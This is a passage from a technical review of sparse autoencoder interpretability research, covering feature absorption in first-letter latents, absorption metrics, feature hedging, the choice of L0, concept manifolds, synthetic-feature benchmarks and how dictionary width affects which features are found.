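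They then let the parent's strength vary slightly, and the parent's latent no longer always switched off when the child was present. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27, enough to reconstruct all of the child and about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent fired at 0.22 to supply the rest. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the child's latent alone reconstructed slightly too much of the parent, and the parent's latent fell to zero. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also occurred when the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time. In that case, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

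A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption can still lower its reconstruction error. If one latent describes both parent and child, the SAE can use another of its $k$ active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features.

### The word "short"

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption in real models, because anyone can check the right answer and every word implies its first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations predicts the answer. They then looked for the SAE latent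 whose encoder vector was most similar to each probe. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest.

These latents looked like first-letter latents, but no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes' F1. The probes could predict the letter from the same activations, so the SAEs had failed to isolate information that was there. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best value varied by letter.

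In one SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S at an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other S words.

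The similarity alone does not show that the model uses this component, so Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction and repeated the test, the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model's answer for "short" therefore depended on the S component of a latent that appears to stand for one word.

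Gaps like this also matter for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, the edit was fairly successful on average, but worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing on a word where it is already zero.

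### How often absorption happens

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. find the latent that represents the letter, along with any others that the F1 test identifies as splits;
2. collect the tokens on which none of these latents fires, although the probe identifies the letter correctly;
3. estimate which other latent has the largest effect on the model's answer for each of these tokens;
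4. count the token as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. Because the first step includes splits, a harmless pair such as the two "L" latents doesn't count as absorption.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs, SAEs with an L1 penalty for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for the same Llama model.

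The rate probably underestimates the problem, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measurement also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it answers, so changing the word's latents has little effect.

A later version of the metric avoids these limits. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, measure how much of the probe direction each latent contributes, instead of how much it affects the model's answer. If the letter's own latents contribute $M$ and the absorbing latents contribute $A$, the score for a token is

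$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score is 1 when the letter's own latents are at zero. It would be 0.78 in the toy case of partial absorption, where the child's latent supplied 0.78 of the parent and the parent's latent supplied 0.22. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. Absorption got worse in all seven as the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once.

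*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured 36 of the SAEBench SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary. A token counted as absorbed if none of the letter's latents fired and another latent supplied at least 40 percent of the probe direction. Averaged over letters, 22 to 32 percent of tokens were absorbed in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, the figure was at most 2.4 percent at every width.

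Their results for five SAEs show how width and L0 affect the letter latents. The absorption figures here pool all tokens, so letters that begin many words count for more. Precision and F1 are for each letter's main latent.

| SAE | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
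| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

At an L0 of 40, the wide TopK SAE absorbed about ten times as many tokens as the narrow one. Letting more latents fire by raising L0 to 160 almost eliminated absorption in the wide SAE, but raising L0 also reduced precision. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a typical letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so it was no longer a useful detector for any of them. Of the five SAEs, the narrowest had the best F1.

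The two groups disagree about ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues rank them worst on absorption, while Zhang and colleagues find average absorption of at most 7.8 percent across letters, far below that of the sparsest TopK SAEs. Differences in how the groups define absorption probably explain much of the disagreement. In the published SAEBench settings, any latent that contributes positively to the probe direction can count as absorbing, however small its share. Zhang and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 have no real letter latents. The best candidates fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took their place. A loose definition could count those misses as absorption.

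### Which latents do the absorbing

In the toy model, the absorbing latent stands for a child that lies entirely inside the parent, but in a real SAE it may overlap the parent only partly. In the 4,000-latent TopK SAE from the table, the main latent for S missed 682 of Zhang and colleagues' test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbed 306. Latent 2108 fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens start with S.

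Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They found 7,067 absorbing latents across all the SAEs they measured, and none fired mainly where the parent's latent fired. This partly follows from the definition, since an absorbing latent fires on tokens where the parent's latent does not. Their stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter. Many of these latents stand for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

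The toy derivation doesn't fully cover this case, because it assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. The effect persisted in Chanin and colleagues' test with 5 percent exceptions, but 44 percent is a much larger share. The gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because the SAEs' letter latents don't match the human concept either. Zhang and colleagues found that a letter's latent usually represents something like "this letter near the start" and fires on many tokens that have the letter in second place. A latent for "st" has fewer exceptions when measured against that broader concept.

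Many latents usually contribute to the gaps in a letter detector. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and the 26 most important accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Repairing a letter detector by adding the latents that fill its gaps would therefore require dozens of them, many of which also fire on words that start with other letters.

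In the toy model, the parent's latent doesn't fire on these tokens because the encoder gives it a reading of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues found a different cause in TopK SAEs with 20 active latents. There, the parent's latent still had a positive reading on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. It didn't fire because other latents had higher readings. Allowing a few more latents to fire would not have helped much in most SAEs, because in those with 80 or more active latents, the parent's latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th.

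Some misses are not caused by absorption. The latent for B misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but of 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly, only one was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other misses to the language model representing the first letter of these words only weakly. In the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, where absorption is common, it explained 50 to 71 percent of the main latents' misses. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose, for each letter, the most selective latent that fires on at least 70 percent of that letter's tokens, absorption explained only 19 percent of the misses across all 36 SAEs.

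### Gaps in concepts that nobody has labelled

Absorption metrics work only for concepts that researchers already know and can label, though they may not need a probe. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens on which a more specific latent fired but the latents for the token's first letter did not. In TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate. But it still requires a list of words that start with each letter, and no comparable list exists for most of what a language model represents.

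The evidence is also narrow because nearly all of it concerns first letters in SAEs trained on the residual stream. The residual stream carries a word's spelling from layer to layer, so a probe can find it there. The output of a single MLP contains only what that MLP adds, which may not include the first letter, so the same test could fail there for reasons unrelated to the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns on the smaller Pythia-160M, which probably represents spelling less well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of SAEBench's metrics, did not include the absorption metric, as Shi and colleagues point out, so small differences in absorption scores deserve caution.

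Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a small model that had learned from simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "her" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. They chose this single example to illustrate the effect, so it is little evidence of how common such gaps are.

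Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's sensitivity without labels. They showed a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and defined sensitivity as the share of the new passages that made the latent fire. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, they found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages do not explain these failures, because in a blind comparison human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of actual examples.

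Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider and rises when more latents can fire (a higher L0), as expected if absorption lowers it. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. But the test doesn't show why a latent fails, and Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one cause of low sensitivity among others. They also had to exclude rare latents and those that depend on long passages, which removed 79 percent of the latents in the widest SAEs.

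The test can miss small gaps, too. If a latent fires on every S word except "short", most of the passages a language model writes in imitation will still contain other S words, so the latent will score close to 1. A latent with high sensitivity doesn't fail often, but it may still fail every time on a particular word.

### Would combining several SAEs fill the gaps?

The SAEs in Gadgil and colleagues' ensembles all have the same design, settings and kind of loss. If absorption lowers the loss for one SAE, it should lower the loss for all, so combining them should not remove it. This is an inference from the training objective. Gadgil and colleagues tested reconstruction, stability, interpretability, concept detection and the removal of spurious correlations, but not absorption.

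How much an ensemble could help depends on whether latents from different runs miss the same words. In the 4,000-latent SAE, the S latent fires on 77 percent of S words. If a second run had a similar latent, a researcher could count a word as an S word when either latent fires. The pair would miss about 5 percent of S words (0.23 × 0.23) if the two latents missed words independently, but still 23 percent if they missed the same words. The researcher would also wrongly count any non-S word on which either latent fires.

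Some gaps are likely to appear in every run and others in only some. The pressure to absorb a parent grows with how often the child occurs, and every run uses the same text, so common words and letter sequences should tend to cause gaps in all runs. But many absorbing latents stand for letter sequences, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents for spelling patterns are often unstable. If an absorbing latent appears in only some runs, the gap it causes should appear only in those runs.

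Boosting, in which each new SAE learns from the error left by the earlier ones, looks less promising for this problem. In the toy example, the absorbing SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. This leaves no error for a second SAE to learn from, so the parent's latent stays silent on the same examples however many SAEs follow. Real SAEs do leave an error, but the absorbed direction is unlikely to be a large part of it. On eight sample words where latent 2108 absorbed the S direction, the latent supplied between 1.1 and 2.1 times as much of that direction as the activation contained. Learning "starts with S" would therefore do little to reduce the next SAE's error on those words.

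An ensemble of SAEs with different widths might do better, because its members would absorb at different rates. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at an L0 of 40, the narrow TopK SAE absorbed 4 percent of tokens and the wide one 41 percent, so the narrow SAE's letter latents could cover many of the words that the wide SAE's miss.

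## What else makes an autoencoder mix or miss features?

Absorption arises when one feature implies another and the SAE has a latent for each. An SAE can also learn wrong directions when it is allowed too few active latents on each input, when it has too few latents in total, or when a concept is not a single direction. Tests on artificial activations with known features help separate these causes.

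### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present, and that an SAE with a lower L0 blends features that tend to occur together. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction.

Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If the latents point exactly along the two features, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent tilts about 34 degrees towards feature 2, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for an average of 0.15. The error falls to zero if the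 first latent points along feature 1 and the second points halfway between the features, but then the SAE has no latent for feature 2 alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same pressure exists for any number of features. Consider the inputs on which features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ is among those allowed to fire. Call this set of inputs $A$. If latent $i$ tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$, the error on these inputs falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while on all other inputs it changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The average error $\mathcal{L}$ therefore has the slope

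$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

Their experiments confirm this for correlated features. They built activations from five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four gained a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could gain a small negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature in this way.

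When the features were uncorrelated, the latents stayed correct, although the proof predicts mixing for any features that ever occur together. This is probably because the proof assumes an SAE without biases. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing then reduces the reconstruction error only if the features are correlated.

A larger test used 50 features with an average of 11 present. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE the true directions and the same L0. Most papers on SAE design compare reconstruction at equal sparsity, and a researcher who did that here would reject the correct SAE. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully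 repair an SAE that had started with an L0 of 2, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

To find a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions overlap. If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, they point in slightly similar directions. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(f_i, f_j)\right|$$

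On the artificial data, this was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an L0 figure are below 100, which they consider too low.

The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best L0. For one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Different latents may also need different L0 values, since some appeared cleaner at 750 than at 200 and others appeared more mixed.

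An L0 of 200 also conflicts with the spelling tests on Gemma 2 2B, where the average F1 of letter latents peaked at an L0 between 25 and 100. Those tests used one or a few latents per letter. The classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on layer 12 of the same model combined 16 latents, so they could still score well on a concept spread over several. A higher L0 may therefore preserve more information about a concept without giving it a clean latent of its own.

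### Too few latents in total

An SAE with the right L0 can still mix features if its dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a latent for one feature then includes part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own, an effect they call hedging.

The parent and child from the absorption example show how it works. The parent direction $p$ is present alone on 20 percent of inputs and together with the child direction $c$ on 5 percent. This time the SAE has one latent and no bias. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$, the average squared error is

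$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$, where the latent represents the parent exactly, the error is 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Chanin and colleagues found the same proportion when they trained such an SAE. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

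Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When the second feature was merely less likely to occur alongside the first, the latent gained a negative component of it. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and the decoder bias took in the missing feature at its average strength. With two latents, the SAE learned both of the correlated features correctly. Hedging and absorption can both distort a parent's latent, but in opposite ways:

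| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that causes it | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for both features |
| Change to the parent's latent | Its encoder subtracts the child | Its encoder and decoder both add some of the child |
| Relation between the features | At least a rough hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

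Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should change as it loses that part. They continued training with and without the new latents, then compared the old latents' decoder directions between the two runs. They measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder directions, beyond what random directions would capture. They used the decoder because absorption involving a new child latent would change only the parent latent's encoder.

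In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was strongest at widths of 4,096 or less. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly use for such links. However, the measure detects any movement in old latents, which might also happen because the SAE has divided a continuous concept differently.

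Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have this problem because the innermost of their nested dictionaries is very small. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that absorption roughly subtracts from a parent's encoder what hedging adds to it. In an artificial example with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma, a milder adjustment improved several benchmark scores, but one weight can't balance hedging and absorption for every pair of features.

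The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the rarer features.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A correct L0 and a correct width make sense only if a model's features are separate, countable directions. Some concepts vary continuously instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, years and colours form other curves and surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call such shapes manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to that of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output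 probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

An SAE can represent a loop with different sets of latents, none more correct than the others. Suppose the loop is a circle in a plane, and four latents point right, left, up and down. Any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them, so the SAE can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. This remains true if all four are rotated together by any angle. An SAE could also use seven latents, one for each day, and activate only one at a time.

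Two such crosses in a plane would still count as matching. But a three-dimensional cross has six arms, and a direction midway between three of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each. Two SAEs could therefore describe a three-dimensional concept equally well and still have latents without a match, so a latent found in only one run might be a new direction within a concept that both runs found.

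Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason why SAEs learn different latents in different runs. They base this on geometry, since their main experiments compare SAE designs and sparsity levels, not seeds. Their argument fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different runs occupy the same region.

An SAE can capture a manifold by using the same few latents to span the space containing it and describe every point. It can also tile the manifold, with each latent firing on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues tested TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial activations built from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured manifolds best when about four latents could fire at once. With fewer, they broke the manifolds into pieces, and with more, they used many redundant latents for each point.

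SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B did something in between. Bhalla and colleagues used five designs and kept only SAEs with an explained variance above 0.85. These SAEs needed far more latents to reconstruct a manifold well than the manifold had dimensions. In the case of calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others represented the decade. A researcher who looked at a single latent would not learn that the SAE represents years as a continuous quantity.

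Comparing directions doesn't show which latents belong together, since latents for different parts of the same curve can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together more or less often than expected from their individual firing rates. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and found an unexpected one for how uncertain scientific measurements are. But they consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to several things.

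### Tests with known features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows how far reconstruction and recovery can diverge. It follows an experimental design that the mathematician Lionel Levine had posed as an open problem. The activations have 64 dimensions and contain 256 known features in random directions. Each feature is present on 1 input in 32, except for those that occur only with a parent, which are much rarer. The design covers 165 combinations of three settings: the share of features that have a parent or child, the L1 penalty and the width. Levine wanted to know when a ReLU SAE would recover the features and when it would merge parents with children.

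Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings and found neither outcome in any of the 200 runs. A run counted as recovery only if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached 0.95. For a typical feature, the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, whereas the closest of 256 random directions would reach about 0.35. Yet the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 percent of an activation's typical squared length.

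Doubling the training steps in the best setting with 256 latents barely changed the typical similarity, which rose from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also ran all 165 settings with a faster training method, for another 3,300 runs, and again found no full recovery and no merging. Width made the most difference to the share of features matched. Doubling it from 256 to 512 latents in one setting raised the share from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

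The strict criterion accounts for some of the failure. In the best setting with 256 latents, 9 percent of features had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but more than half would pass the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to match latents between runs. The SAEs were also far from sparse. With 256 latents, 29 to 48 percent were active on a typical input, or about 75 to 123 latents in a 64-dimensional space. An SAE that can combine more directions than there are dimensions can rebuild almost any activation, even if the directions are meaningless. Researchers normally train SAEs for language models to have far fewer active latents per input than dimensions, so this result provides little direct evidence about them.

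In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally common features in a sparser test, where only 20 features were present on average and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. A second version of the test made some features thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs then explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

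| Test | SAE | Latents per true feature | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks*, unequal frequencies | TopK | 1 | 43% |
| *Sanity Checks*, unequal frequencies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 1 | 7–9% |
| Plascencia, nine settings | ReLU with L1 penalty | 1 | 0–0.5% |
| Plascencia, one setting | ReLU with L1 penalty | 2 | 3.6% |

*SynthSAEBench* is closer in scale to a real model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time, and some are correlated. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. The benchmark measures how well each latent detects the feature it most resembles, rather than the share of features recovered. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features,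 so the activations contained information the SAEs failed to separate.

### Why good reconstruction does not imply recovery

Rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error. In the second version of the *Sanity Checks* test, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. An SAE could therefore miss more than half the features but only about 1 percent of the occurrences. The SAEs in that test recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

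Wrong directions can also reconstruct activations better than right ones, as they do when L0 is too low. *SynthSAEBench* tests a design called matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matching pursuit explained the most variance of any design but was poor at recovering features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the best latents.

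Large dictionaries reconstruct fairly well even when their directions are random. *Sanity Checks* trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160. Explained variance was 0.85 for an ordinary SAE and 0.58 for one whose decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. It was 0.79 when each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and interpretability scores were then close to those of ordinary SAEs.

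The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similarity limit of 0.8 still lets the directions change considerably. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts true feature satisfies the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The encoder had no such limit, so it could learn to detect the feature accurately. These SAEs may therefore have learned more about the model than the word "random" suggests. The result for fixed directions doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a substantial part of explained variance doesn't require learned directions.

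### What artificial data can show about real models

A single artificial dataset on which an autoencoder reconstructs the data well but recovers its features poorly is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery. Researchers can also change one property of artificial data at a time, such as the correlation between two features, which they can't do in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* also argues that an SAE design that fails on its data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the data consists of linear directions, exactly as SAEs assume.

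These percentages don't carry over to language models. TopK's recovery ranged from 99.9 to 43 percent when only the feature frequencies changed, and nobody knows the frequencies, correlations or number of features in a language model. Some tests may also be harder than the real task because their features are more crowded. In *Sanity Checks*, 20 features share 100 dimensions, while its SAEs for Gemma use 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The crowding in *SynthSAEBench* is milder, but the paper estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features to be as crowded.

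Rankings of SAE designs on artificial data only sometimes hold on real models. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but reconstruct poorly on both *SynthSAEBench* and real models. TopK's large advantage in *Sanity Checks* did not reappear on Gemma, where TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored close to fully trained ones, as other designs had. Artificial features are usually straight lines in random directions, so most of these tests leave out the curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

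## What do wider autoencoders find, and what do they still miss?

The most obvious way to find more of a model's features is to give the SAE more latents. Anthropic's widest SAEs grew from about 131,000 latents in 2023 to 34 million in 2024. To judge what the extra latents contribute, researchers compare SAEs of different widths trained on the same activations.

### Early results on splitting and rare concepts

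Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. Their narrowest dictionary had 512 latents, one of which fired on base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed at first to follow no rule, but the researchers then noticed that it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

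Bricken and colleagues named this effect feature splitting. They conjectured that an SAE with unlimited width would find an ideal set of features, and that each latent in a narrower SAE summarizes a cluster of similar features. If so, width would mainly set the level of detail, and choosing exactly the right width would matter less. But latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so they did not form a simple tree.

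Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. Many latents in the wider SAEs were dead by the end of training, so the number of live latents grew much more slowly than the width:

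| Latents | Dead | Live latents (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents are an example of splitting. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes concepts that appeared only in wider SAEs. For example, the two wider SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, while the narrowest had no similar latents.

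Even in the widest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase that named it, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation matched the concept. This procedure would miss a latent that fired only weakly. The model may also be able to name a borough without having a separate direction for it at the layer the SAE was trained on.

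Rare concepts were the most likely to have no latent. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for the same chance.

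Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of computing power. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computing power needed is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million to a billion live latents would then take roughly 7,000 times as much computing power, even if no latents died. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in that one layer. They expected that finding every feature in all layers would take far more computing power than training the language model itself.

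An SAE's reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The borough test therefore measures how many concepts have their own latent, which is a stricter standard than how much information the SAE keeps.

### Testing whether the extra latents add anything

Examples such as San Francisco and earthquakes show that wider dictionaries contain both finer versions of old latents and new ones. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate the two. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all with the same L1 penalty:

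| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Replacing the activation with zeros counts as 0 percent, and leaving it unchanged counts as 100.

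Leask and colleagues use their 0.7 threshold to sort the latents in the wider of two SAEs. They call a latent novel if its decoder direction matches none in the narrower SAE, and a reconstruction latent if it matches at least one.

One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the wider SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. This suggests that the narrower SAE was missing something about the phrase.

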